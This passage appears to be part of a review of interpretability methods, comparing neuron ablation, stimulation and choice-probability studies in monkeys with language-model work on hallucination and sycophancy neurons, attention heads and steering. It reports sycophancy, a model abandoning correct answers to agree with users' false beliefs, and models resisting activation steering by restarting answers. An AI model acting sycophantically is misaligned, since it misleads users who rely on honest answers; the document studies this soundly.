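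Normalisation can also restore part of a loss without any later neuron changing. If the removed output pointed in roughly the same direction as the rest of the model's state, removing it shortens the state, and the final normalisation enlarges what is left. In the example above, normalisation would have to enlarge the remaining 3.0 logits by 47% to restore the original 4.4, which is more than removing one neuron is likely to cause. As a rough estimate, Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. The effect also depends on what replaces the removed output. For one head, on the tokens where it contributed most, setting its output to zero shortened the state every time, compared with 91% of the time when they substituted its output from unrelated text. Scaling neurons with α = 0 likewise sets their output to zero.

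Duplicate signals are a third source of robustness. Suppose two neurons respond to false premises, and a later neuron becomes fully active if either one responds. Removing one leaves the later neuron fully active because the other was already supplying the same signal, so no component has to change its output in response to the loss.

More recent work disputes whether the model is responding to a loss at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the difference in logits between the right and wrong answers. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons gradually, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. They wrote the contribution of a later unit as:

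contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal: 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neuron's value is halfway between its values for the true and false statements, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite statement. The constants "own" and γ are fixed for each later unit (strictly, "own" has one value for true statements and another for false ones). A unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes −1 in the intact model and 0.5 at λ = 0. A researcher who compared only these two points would think the unit had compensated for the missing signal, although its contribution follows the same straight line for all values of λ.

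Of the 81 later units that the chosen neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is an opposition already present in the intact model, which is released when the neurons are removed. They attribute at most 4.5% of self-repair to normalisation, much less than Rushing and Nanda do. However, they mostly swapped one natural value for another instead of deleting a component, and such a swap need not shorten the state. Their results cover one task, with a single-token answer, and units whose output vectors favoured words such as "true" or "wrong".

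Their analysis also shows why α = 0 may not remove a neuron's signal. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, so the neutral value is 2, halfway between them. Setting the activation to 0 on the true statement takes it past the value for a false statement, and the later layers receive a stronger signal of falsehood than they normally would. On the false statement, the same change strengthens the correct signal. If the two activations were 3 and −3, zero would be neutral. Researchers who have matched pairs of prompts can set the neuron to the halfway value as well as to zero and compare the results.

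### Removing growing sets of neurons

The most direct way to reveal backups and duplicates is to remove more and more of them together. In monkeys, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger eye movements. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, explains that permanent loss of either brain structure causes only a temporary deficit, whereas loss of both causes a lasting one. Removing only one at a time would have suggested that neither was important.

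*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a text such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary" over "John" by 2.57 logits on average. Three attention heads contribute strongly to this preference. Removing all three lowers the margin only to 2.29, because eight backup heads increase their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

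To find backups, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads already gone, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94. The best score based only on the intact model reached 0.67, since a backup that does little in the intact model looks much like an irrelevant head. The backups also took over gradually as the researchers removed one, two and then three of the main heads. This is closer to the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues describe than to a switch. Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. In twelve further tests, the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with a separate measure of repair.

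Gong and colleagues worked with attention heads, but the same approach would suit MLP neurons. A study of H-Neurons could first remove the chosen set, then also remove the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with it, doubling the total removed at each step. A flat curve followed by a sharp drop would suggest that the added neurons had been compensating for the chosen ones. Compensation could then also explain the near-zero effects of suppressing hallucination neurons, since those studies removed only one set at a time.

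A large enough removal will damage any behaviour, so each step needs a control set with equally large contributions from the same layers. As a control of this kind, Gong and colleagues used sets of three other heads whose removal did about as much damage as removing the main ones. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups (AUC 0.40). *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model, where compensation depended on what the removed part had computed and not on the size of the disturbance.

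### Following the effect across an answer

A language model takes its own earlier tokens as input, so an answer can start under the influence of an intervention and later recover. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards an irrelevant topic at every token while they answered "explain how" questions. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and started again. It did so in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and in 3.8% of all answers the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models improved in this way in under 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

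Much of this recovery depends on the text already in the answer rather than on detecting the intervention. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. The text does not explain all of it, however, because the steered model stayed on topic better after a restart than when the researchers supplied an on-topic beginning of the same length. They also counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that drifted back to the question without comment.

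These experiments show that scoring only the finished answer can hide an effect, but they added a vector, so they do not show how often a model recovers from the removal of neurons. A model with some neurons removed might accept a false premise in its first sentence and correct it in the third, and a judge who read the whole answer would probably record no change. Researchers can score the first sentence and the full answer separately. They can also have the intact model continue from the altered model's opening. If the intact model corrects the premise as often as the altered model does, reading the text is enough to explain the recovery.

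### Retraining the model and testing again

McKenzie and colleagues also retrained one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on artificial examples of self-correction. The model then attempted to correct itself more often, but the attempts were no more likely to succeed. This experiment tests whether training can teach a model to resist steering, not whether a model can learn to do without particular neurons.

To test that, researchers would hold the chosen neurons at zero while they trained the rest of the model further, then measure the behaviour with the neurons still at zero. They would also need to give an intact model the same training, because training alone may change the behaviour. Suppose a model complies with 60% of false premises, 40% after the removal and 58% after retraining. If the intact model stays at 60% after the same training, the rest of the network has learned to replace nearly all of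 what the neurons did. If the intact model rises to 78%, the gap is still 20 percentage points, so the network has not compensated for the removal.

Retraining a third model with control neurons held at zero would show how well the network recovers from losing any neurons of similar size. If restoring the original neurons at the end raises compliance well above the level of the retrained intact model, the network probably now contains both the original mechanism and its replacement.

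Recovery after retraining would show that other parts of the network can learn the behaviour, but not that they contributed to it before the neurons were removed. Similarly, the monkey with the small MT lesion returned to normal within a week, but we can't tell from this how much the surviving areas had contributed before the injury. A developer who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting neurons, however, may care more about how quickly it returns with further training than about how the original model produced it.

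## Separating sufficiency, necessity and normal use

Amplifying a set of neurons tests a different claim from removing them, and neither shows what the neurons do when nobody intervenes. The table lists three claims a scaling study might make and the conditions each needs.

| Claim | Meaning | Conditions to state |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Changing the neurons can change the behaviour | How far the researchers changed them, on which prompts, and with the rest of the model intact |
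| Necessity | The behaviour fails without the neurons | What replaced their activity, in which task, and how long the system had to adjust |
| Normal use | The neurons' ordinary variation produces ordinary variation in the behaviour | Which prompts or trials count as ordinary |

### Two small networks

Imagine a network whose output is on whenever unit A, unit B or both are active.

| A | B | Output | Output with A forced on | Output with A removed |
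|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | On | Off |
| On | Off | On | On | Off |
| Off | On | On | On | On |
| On | On | On | On | On |

Forcing A on can turn on the output, so A is sufficient. But removing A turns the output off only when B is inactive. If the two units were always active together, the middle rows would never occur, and removing A would never change the output.

A second network has a unit K whose activation is 1 on every input, and a unit X whose activation is 1 on some inputs and 0 on others. The output is on only when the two activations add up to at least 2. Removing either unit keeps the output off on every input, so both are necessary, and a researcher who only removed units would find them equally important. But because K's activation never changes, only X explains why the output is on for some inputs and off for others.

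*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the internal workings of AI models, uses a stricter definition, in which a component is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) applied such a test to a model of protein sequences by setting all but a few chosen components to zero and checking whether those few reproduced the behaviour. Unit A would pass this test, but the H-Neurons could not, because a few dozen neurons cannot produce a sentence on their own. The weaker definition in the table is the useful one for such small sets.

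### Choice probability

When a monkey sees exactly the same weak motion many times, it sometimes answers "up" and sometimes "down", and the firing of its MT neurons also varies from trial to trial. Choice probability measures how closely a neuron's firing is related to the monkey's answers. It is the chance that the neuron fired more on a random trial where the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction than on a random trial where it chose the other direction.

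For example, suppose an "up" neuron fired 12, 15 and 18 times on three trials with the answer "up", and 10, 14 and 16 times on three trials with the answer "down". The "up" trial has the higher count in six of the nine possible pairs, so the choice probability is 0.67. A neuron unrelated to the choice would have a choice probability of 0.5. The motion has to be the same on every trial, because strong upward motion would otherwise raise both the neuron's firing and the number of "up" answers, even if the neuron had no influence on the answer.

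Choice probability is measured without intervening on the neuron, but it is not direct evidence of normal use. Researchers at first assumed that random variation in a neuron's firing carried forward into the decision. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, describe two other possibilities. The decision may feed back to the neuron, or something else, such as reward or movement planning, may influence both. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* also warns that signals from later stages can produce choice probabilities that misrepresent what a neuron contributes.

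Correlation among neurons is a problem even without feedback. Suppose the brain decides by averaging the activity of 100 neurons, and let ρ be the correlation between one neuron's activity and that average. If activity follows a bell curve and the two answers are equally common, then:

choice probability = ½ + (2/π) arcsin(ρ/√2)

A neuron outside the average can still have a high ρ if its activity rises and falls with that of the neurons in the average. The table compares the choice probabilities of a neuron in the average and one outside it, assuming every pair of neurons is equally correlated.

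| Correlation between neurons | Neuron in the average | Neuron outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Even a weak correlation between neurons makes a bystander almost indistinguishable from a contributor. In real data, correlations also differ between pairs, so the bystander could easily score higher.

Silencing neurons can help to separate these explanations. Hou and colleagues recorded local field potentials in MT and in V4, a visual area they tested with a form task. Local field potentials are voltage changes around an electrode that partly reflect the signals coming into an area. Those incoming signals continue when a drug stops the local neurons from firing. The researchers calculated choice probabilities from the strength of the field potentials in different frequency bands. At 70–150 Hz, silencing lowered the average from 0.521 to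 0.501, which is no better than chance. At 30–70 Hz, the average was 0.526 before silencing and 0.521 after.

The silenced neurons could no longer send signals to the rest of the brain, so their influence on the choice cannot explain the link that remained at 30–70 Hz. The loss of the link at 70–150 Hz is weaker evidence that they normally influence the choice, because activity in that band closely follows local firing and would probably lose its link to the choice when firing stopped, whatever had caused the link.

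### The disputed role of area LIP

Many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) are active when a monkey plans to look at a particular place. When the monkey reports the direction of moving dots by looking at one of two targets, the neurons for a target become more active as evidence for that target builds up. Their activity climbs faster when the motion is stronger, but reaches about the same level just before the eyes move. This is how the running total in the accumulation model should behave.

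Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen, in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task* (2006), stimulated 24 sites in two monkeys. The current shifted choices towards the neurons' target as much as if an extra 2.1% of the dots had moved towards it for one monkey, and 1.0% for the other. At 23 of the 24 sites, it also slowed choices of the opposite target. The current did not seem to act on the eye movements themselves, because it never triggered one, and when only one target appeared and the monkey had nothing to decide, it changed average reaction times by less than 2 milliseconds.

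Stimulation in LIP affected the timing of choices more than the choices themselves. Among sites with similar effects on response times, stimulating MT shifted choices by the equivalent of 11.1% of the dots on average, compared with 1.6% for LIP. Hanks and colleagues explain this with the accumulation model. Extra activity in MT adds to the evidence at every moment, so its effect builds up, whereas extra activity in LIP gives the total a fixed head start. In the fitted model, the head start was 17% of the distance to the bound in one monkey and 5% in the other.

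Ten years later, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, silenced the same area, LIP, with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. They first recorded from LIP and MT in two monkeys and found the usual climbing activity in LIP. Silencing MT lowered the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% over six sessions, while silencing LIP lowered it by a statistically insignificant 3.7% over 21 sessions. Yet LIP activity predicted the monkeys' choices better, with an average choice probability of 0.70, compared with 0.54 in MT.

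The test statistic for LIP implies a 95% interval from roughly a 9% loss of sensitivity to a 2% gain, so a loss as large as the one from silencing MT is very unlikely. The experiment is less informative about bias, because the margin of error on the average sideways shift was about 26 times the shift. It might not have detected a bias as small as the one Hanks and colleagues produced.

Electrodes next to the injection confirmed that the drug silenced LIP. In another task, where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, the drug reduced their choices of the target on the affected side by about 9%.

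Katz and colleagues suggest that the decision signals in LIP may be feedback from other areas or a by-product of long training. They also point out that a current in LIP can activate connected areas, so the stimulation results may not show that LIP itself contributes. Hanks and colleagues had already accepted part of this objection, because they could not rule out that the current sent signals backwards along nerve fibres into areas that provide LIP's input. The objection does not apply to signals travelling forwards from LIP, because LIP would have to send such signals to influence a decision in the ordinary way.

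The main objection to the silencing result is that the brain may have compensated for the silenced area. Katz and colleagues checked for this by tracking performance within and across sessions, testing the monkeys in 13 sessions while the drug was still flowing in, and running six sessions with both targets on the affected side, where the intact hemisphere should help less. They found no sign of an initial deficit that later faded.

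Jeurissen and colleagues silenced more of LIP and found a temporary bias, which supports this objection. They also suggest that the conspicuous moving patterns in the 2016 experiment may have discouraged the monkeys from accumulating evidence over time, in which case the task might not have needed LIP. Katz and colleagues had also used the classic moving dots and found no impairment, but in only two experiments.

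The results are compatible if LIP can influence a decision and its sudden loss can bias the decision, but the monkey can tell the directions apart without LIP. Jeurissen and colleagues state the general point that "causation does not imply necessity".

The normal use of LIP is less settled. Seideman, Stanford and Salinas (2022), in *A conflict between spatial selection and evidence accumulation in area LIP*, trained two monkeys to judge motion under time pressure. As the evidence got stronger and choices became more accurate, the LIP signal that selects a target got weaker. It should have grown if it represented the accumulated evidence. The way a monkey reports its choice may matter too. So, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, trained monkeys to make one eye movement when they had decided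 and a later one to report their choice. They report that this demand divided the decision process between distinct representations in parietal cortex.

### Roles that change with training

Whether an area is necessary can also depend on what the animal has learned. *Structure and Function Come Unglued in the Visual Cortex* (Wallisch and Movshon, 2008) discusses an experiment by Chowdhury and DeAngelis on depth perception. Monkeys first learned a coarse task, judging whether a surface within a cloud of dots was nearer or farther than the point they were looking at. Silencing area MT made them worse at it. They then learned a fine task, judging whether a disc was slightly in front of or behind the ring around it. After this training, silencing MT impaired neither task.

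The responses of the MT neurons had not changed. Chowdhury and DeAngelis concluded that later areas had stopped relying on them. MT signals are unreliable for fine differences in depth, so the monkeys' brains may have switched to a better source and then used it for the coarse task too.

Liu and Pack (2017), in *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training*, found a similar change for motion itself. Silencing MT impaired the monkeys' judgements after training with moving dots, but had little effect after training with gratings (striped patterns). Liu and Pack also report that, depending on training, stimulation could either bias the monkeys' judgements or merely add noise to them.

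People may show the same kind of change. *Increase in MST activity correlates with visual motion learning* describes an experiment in which volunteers practised judging displays where all the dots moved together. Afterwards, magnetic stimulation of the human counterpart of MT no longer disrupted their judgements of motion, but stimulation of V3a, another visual area, did.

Gao and colleagues found that H-Neurons predict hallucination both before and after instruction training. The MT neurons also kept their responses throughout the depth training, but they lost their role in the coarse task. Later layers could similarly use the H-Neurons' signal differently after instruction training. To find out, researchers would have to scale the neurons in both versions of the model.

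### The trouble with "necessary and sufficient"

Some biologists object to calling neurons "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour. The phrase can make limited results from activating and silencing neurons sound like a complete explanation. In logic, if A is necessary and sufficient for B, then B occurs in exactly the cases where A does. Activation and silencing experiments almost never show this. A current in MT biases a monkey's answer only if the monkey has learned the task, is watching the dots and can move its eyes, so activity in MT is not sufficient by itself. The depth experiment shows that failing after an area is silenced doesn't mean the animal could never manage without it.

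*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises similar concerns about language-model experiments that change some components, find a change in behaviour and describe those components as "the mechanism". Such an experiment establishes only that the model's average output differs with and without the intervention. Changing other components might have had the same effect. An average over many inputs also does not establish that the components were necessary, because necessity means that the model would have answered a particular input differently without them.

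*Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind such claims. One common assumption is that the intervention has not activated a normally dormant parallel pathway. If it has, the altered model may produce the behaviour through a pathway that the unaltered model never uses.

Still, there is a good practical case for keeping the terms, because activating neurons and silencing them give different information and researchers need short names for the two results. Including the conditions in the claim removes most of the confusion. For example, "tripling these neurons' activations makes this model accept more false premises" is harder to mistake for a logical equivalence than "these neurons are sufficient for over-compliance". Claims of necessity also need to state a degree, because behaviour rarely disappears altogether. The monkeys with MT silenced lost about two-thirds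 of their sensitivity, so MT was necessary for their normal performance but not for every judgement of motion.

### Testing the three claims in a language model

To test sufficiency in a way relevant to normal use, researchers should keep the amplified activations within their natural range. They can record each neuron's activation on thousands of ordinary prompts and use a high percentile, such as the 99th, as its ceiling. If a neuron's activation is 0.8 on a given prompt and its ceiling is 1.5, α can go up to about 1.9, whereas α = 3 would raise the activation to 2.4. The combination of activations could still be unnatural, because 35 neurons might never all be near their ceilings at the same time. Removing the neurons tests necessity, although compensation can complicate the result, as described in the previous section.

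Swapping activations between prompts can test both sufficiency and necessity using values the neurons take naturally. Researchers run the model on two matched prompts. For example, the model might answer a question about the colour of a crow's feathers but correct the premise of one about a cat's feathers. They then rerun one prompt with the chosen neurons set to their activations from the other. Swapping in both directions matters because the results can differ, as the table shows for two units that are both on in one run and both off in the other.

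| The output requires | A's "on" value placed in the "off" run | A's "off" value placed in the "on" run |
|---|---|---|
| Either unit | Output turns on | Output stays on |
| Both units | Output stays off | Output turns off |

A researcher who tested only one direction of the swap would miss A's role in one of these networks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* recommends testing both directions as a practical step towards separating sufficiency from necessity.

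In a real model the effects are usually partial. Suppose the log-odds of answering rather than correcting the premise are 3 for the crow prompt and −2 for the cat prompt, a gap of 5. If the crow activations raise the log-odds for the cat prompt to −1.5, they close 10% of the gap. If the cat activations lower the log-odds for the crow prompt to 2.8, they close 4% of it. The neurons would then account for some of the difference between the prompts, and other components for most of it.

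The result depends on the pair of prompts. Crows and cats differ in more than whether they have feathers, so the swapped neurons might respond to birds rather than to false premises. Comparing two questions with false premises, one whose premise the model accepts and one whose premise it corrects, would test over-compliance more directly, but the questions would be harder to match in other respects. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites evidence that the measure of behaviour and the size of the swapped component also affect the outcome. Swapping therefore shows that a component contributes under a particular set-up, but does not fully explain how the model reaches its answer.

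Normal use is the hardest of the three to test because a language model has no direct equivalent of trial-to-trial noise. Its activations are essentially identical each time it runs on the same text. Sampling introduces variation only once the model has chosen different tokens, and by then the neurons may be responding to what the model has written. This is like feedback from the decision in the brain, so measuring activity after the model has written "yes" would be like recording from the monkey after it had moved its eyes.

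One solution is to ask the same question in many different wordings and measure the neurons just before the answer begins. Researchers can calculate a choice probability for each neuron from its activations before the two kinds of answer. To hold difficulty fixed, they can choose wordings that have the same log-odds when the neurons are held at their average activation. The model's ordinary log-odds already include whatever the neurons contribute, so matching on those would remove the effect that the test is meant to find.

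A neuron could pass this test without affecting the model's leaning, so an intervention is also needed. Holding the neurons at their average activation removes their variation but keeps their typical output. If the standard deviation of the log-odds across wordings is 1.0 normally and 0.9 with the neurons held constant, the variance has fallen from 1.00 to 0.81. On this measure, the neurons' natural variation accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the model's leaning. An always-on unit such as K would account for none of it, however much damage removing it caused.

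The H-Neurons study covers only part of this list:

| Test | Did Gao and colleagues run it? |
|---|---|
| Amplify within the natural range | In part: they raised α to 3 for every neuron, without a ceiling based on its natural activity |
| Remove the neurons | Yes, for over-compliance |
| Swap activations between matched prompts | No |
| Predict the answer from natural variation at fixed difficulty | No: they predicted errors across different questions |

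They also discarded questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which would have been the most useful ones for the last test. With those questions, researchers could check whether H-Neuron activity differs before right and wrong answers to the same question.

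## Reading the claims about sycophancy neurons step by step

The evidence that H-Neurons affect sycophancy comes from one pushback test. In a separate study, *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) retrained about 3% of the MLP neurons in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and report that both became less sycophantic. They call these neurons the ones "most responsible" for the behaviour, which is a much stronger claim than saying that the neurons predict it.

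### What the researchers retrained

O'Brien and colleagues generated 20,000 prompts, many of which suggest a false belief to the model. In one, the user asks which movement the German artists' group Die Brücke belonged to and adds that an expert panel has settled on Impressionism. The sycophantic answer is Impressionism, but the group was Expressionist. The researchers used about 1,200 of the prompts to train a probe to distinguish sycophantic answers from honest ones.

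The probe's inputs were features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers converted the probe's weights back into the model's own coordinates and kept the largest, positive or negative, until these made up 20% of the total. The selection can therefore include units that predict an honest answer, unlike the H-Neurons, which all had positive weights. The probe's accuracy is unclear because the paper gives it as 93–100% in one place and about 80% in another.

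The selected units may not be MLP neurons in the sense used so far. The converted list has one number for each entry of the MLP's input, the state that every neuron in the layer reads, and a layer has several times as many neurons as input entries. For each selected entry, the researchers unfroze one column in each of the two matrices that read the state and one row of the matrix that writes to it. In the usual storage layout, all the layer's neurons use these weights to read and write that entry. If the model's weights were stored this way, the researchers retrained a small part of every neuron in the chosen layers rather than a few whole neurons.

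### Why retraining differs from scaling

Even with the right neurons, retraining differs from scaling. Scaling changes a neuron's contribution from zw to αzw, so the neuron still responds to the same inputs and writes along the same line. Retraining changes the contribution to z′w′, so the neuron can respond to different inputs and write a different vector, with both adjusted to reduce errors on the new examples.

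A neuron that used to respond to lists of dates could therefore learn to respond to a user's opinion and make an honest answer more likely. Successful retraining shows that the chosen weights can learn the new behaviour, but those weights may have had nothing to do with the old one. The nearest equivalent in the monkey experiments is training rather than stimulation. Practice at fine depth judgements changed how much the monkeys relied on area MT, while MT neurons kept their responses, so an experimenter could not have told from the improvement alone which cells had changed roles.

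Training can also change sycophancy when the examples have nothing to do with it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no instruction training, on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint towards a wrong answer. In chat format, the model then chose a user's suggested wrong answer at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Training on 200 examples of computer code had about the same effect.

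Much of this new behaviour depended on attention heads that already existed. When Gupta and colleagues reset the outputs of eight heads to the values they had without the hint, 54% to 73% of the changed answers reverted in the models trained on assistant examples. Retraining MLP weights in Gemma could likewise work by changing the signals that reach attention heads in later layers. In that case, the heads would be at least as plausible a source of the sycophancy as the retrained weights.

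### What an agreement rate of 50% means

In three of the tests, the model chooses between a sycophantic answer and a neutral one, on questions about language-technology research, philosophy and politics. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic choices. "Other selection" refers to models that O'Brien and colleagues retrained in the same way, after choosing the weights with a probe on the raw activations.

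| Model and test | Original | Retrained | Other selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, research | 91.3 | 50.0 | 50.3 |
| 2B, philosophy | 90.4 | 50.2 | 54.0 |
| 2B, politics | 50.2 | 79.6 | 86.4 |
| 9B, research | 98.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |
| 9B, philosophy | 98.7 | 60.8 | 69.6 |
| 9B, politics | 74.2 | 86.1 | 92.2 |

O'Brien and colleagues write that sycophancy fell on all three tests. But their figures show it rose on the political questions in both models, by 29 percentage points in the smaller one and 12 in the larger.

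The drops to 50% are also ambiguous, because a model can reach that score without judging anything. Suppose users hold each view equally often and the sycophantic answer comes first half the time. The table shows three models that would each score 50%, alongside one that always agrees with the user.

| Model's behaviour | Agreement | Same answer if the user's view is reversed | Same answer if the options swap places |
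|---|---|---|---|
| Judges for itself | 50% | Always | Always |
| Always picks the first option | 50% | Always | Never |
| Picks at random | 50% | Half the time | Half the time |
| Always agrees with the user | 100% | Never | Always |

Researchers could separate these cases by asking each question four times, once for each combination of user view and option order. The log-odds would also help. They are near zero on each question for a model indifferent between the options, but for a model with its own opinions they are far from zero, positive on some questions and negative on others.

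Guessing cannot explain all the results. In the 9B model, random answers to 31% of the research questions and 78% of the philosophy questions would produce the observed falls, if the model otherwise behaved as before. But guessing can only move a score towards 50%, and the political scores moved away from it. The retrained models may have developed a fixed preference for certain answers or positions that happened to match the user's view more often on the political test. Or they may have become more deferential about politics. Reversing the users' views would distinguish these explanations.

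Percentage points also make the 9B model look more resistant than it was. Its score on the research questions fell by 15 points, compared with 41 for the 2B model. In log-odds, the fall was 2.6 for the 9B model and 2.3 for the 2B model, though log-odds calculated from averages are only a rough guide.

The remaining tests are just as mixed. After retraining, both models mirrored the user's position less on the Syco-Bench benchmark but went along with delusional statements more. Another test has 53 questions, 27 of which measure sycophancy. On those 27, the 2B model made 10 sycophantic choices both before and after retraining, while the 9B model went from 9 to 12.

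O'Brien and colleagues aimed to preserve the models' general abilities but report no test of them. They warn that training so few neurons can easily cause "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of abilities a model had learned. Without a test of accuracy, lower agreement could partly reflect such forgetting.

### The missing random neurons

None of the baselines retrains randomly chosen neurons. Two are existing methods. One retrains the model on synthetic examples, and the other retrains only 48 attention heads. Both used different training data from the main method, so a difference in results could come from the data or from the choice of weights. Retraining the 48 heads hardly changed the scores on the three tests above, but this doesn't show that heads matter less than neurons.

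The selection based on raw activations is more informative because it used the same layers and data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the two probes gave their largest weights to quite different units. Yet both sets of retrained models changed in the same way, with large falls on research and philosophy and a rise on politics. Perhaps both probes found model weights that matter for sycophancy. It is at least as likely that, with this training data, retraining most selections of that size would have produced the same changes.

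To test whether the selection mattered, researchers could retrain several random sets of the same size in the same layers, with the same data and number of training steps. If the 2B model's score on the research questions still fell from 91% to about 50%, the selection would have contributed little. They could also freeze the selected weights and retrain an equal number of others. If sycophancy fell just as much, the selected weights were not needed for the correction.

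### Attention heads that respond to the user

Other studies trace sycophancy mainly to attention. They have good reason to look there, because attention must carry the user's opinion to the position where the model answers before MLP neurons at that position can respond to it. MLP neurons could still process the opinion before or after this step, so evidence that attention heads are involved does not rule out a role for MLP neurons.

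*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. The researchers studied pushback in which the user names no alternative answer. Probes on MLP activations in Gemma-3-4B detected switches from a correct answer to a wrong one with up to 97.3% accuracy. They then steered different parts of two models along the probes' directions, and along random directions for comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the models abandoned.

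| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6 | 44.7 |

Steering the MLPs along the probe's direction did no better than steering them along a random one. This is another case of a signal that is easy to read but gives little control. The researchers steered the output of whole MLP layers, so the result does not test individual neurons.

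The result for attention heads is convincing in Llama but not in Gemma. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 164 questions, of which the models first answered about 85 to 90 correctly. If so, Gemma's fall from 40.7% to 34.4% would mean it abandoned 31 of 90 answers instead of 35 of 86. Chance could easily produce that difference. Llama's fall is much larger than chance would explain, but random steering accounts for about a third of it.

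In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) followed the process in more detail. They gave three models multiple-choice questions, with and without a statement such as "I believe the answer is (B)". In Llama-3.1-8B, a few attention heads bring the user's opinion to the answer position by about layer 16. From layer 17 on, other heads retrieve an answer, and the opinion biases which one.

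To separate the two groups of heads, Chen and colleagues also swapped the labels of two options in prompts that stated no opinion, so the model had to retrieve a different letter to answer correctly. Heads in the later layers affected the answer whether or not the user had stated an opinion. The early "opinion heads" affected it only when the user had stated one, so they do not simply help the model choose a letter.

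When the researchers replaced the outputs of the four most influential opinion heads with their values from the prompt without an opinion, sycophantic answers fell from 100% to 13.5%. The starting rate is 100% because they kept only questions on which the opinion had changed the model's answer. Any disturbance could only lower that rate, so a comparison with random heads is especially important, but they do not report one. They do show that setting any one opinion head's output to zero lowered accuracy on prompts without an opinion by at most 6%, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The effect was spread across more heads in the other two models, where replacing ten heads left sycophancy rates of 18.6% and 23.0%.

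Gupta and colleagues made the comparison with random heads for a related set of heads. They tested four kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and a false record of the model's earlier answer. In three models, resetting eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the hints had changed, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. This is strong evidence that the heads matter for these multiple-choice questions. However, the same heads had only a modest effect on answers in the model's own words.

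### Swapping the last layer and steering two directions

Earlier work placed sycophancy in the final layers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that seven models chose a particular wrong answer more often when the prompt stated an opinion, at an average rate of 63.7%. They then swapped activations between prompts with and without the opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, inserting activations from the prompt without the opinion into the run with it cut sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%.

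The experiment swapped the states of a whole layer, which in Llama was the last one. By then the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so swapping the states is almost the same as swapping the answers. The experiment would probably give similar results for any behaviour that differs between two prompts. It does not show where the opinion entered the computation, and Wang and colleagues report no swaps at other layers. Their result is compatible with the early opinion heads, since a change that starts in layer 12 will still be present in layer 32.

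Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, asked how much of a model's sycophancy depends on the directions researchers use to steer it. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B either to be sycophantic or to avoid sycophancy, and had another model score the answers. The behavioural gap is the difference between the two average scores. On 300 questions, steering the sycophantic model along one direction while it processed the prompt closed 54.5% of the gap. Steering it along a second direction while it wrote the response closed 21.0%, and doing both closed 74.9%.

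The combined effect is almost the sum of the separate ones (75.5%), so the two interventions overlap very little. Measuring only one would miss much of the available control. But both interventions moved the model's state by twice the natural difference between the two instructions, so these percentages show how well steering works at that strength, not how much the directions normally contribute.

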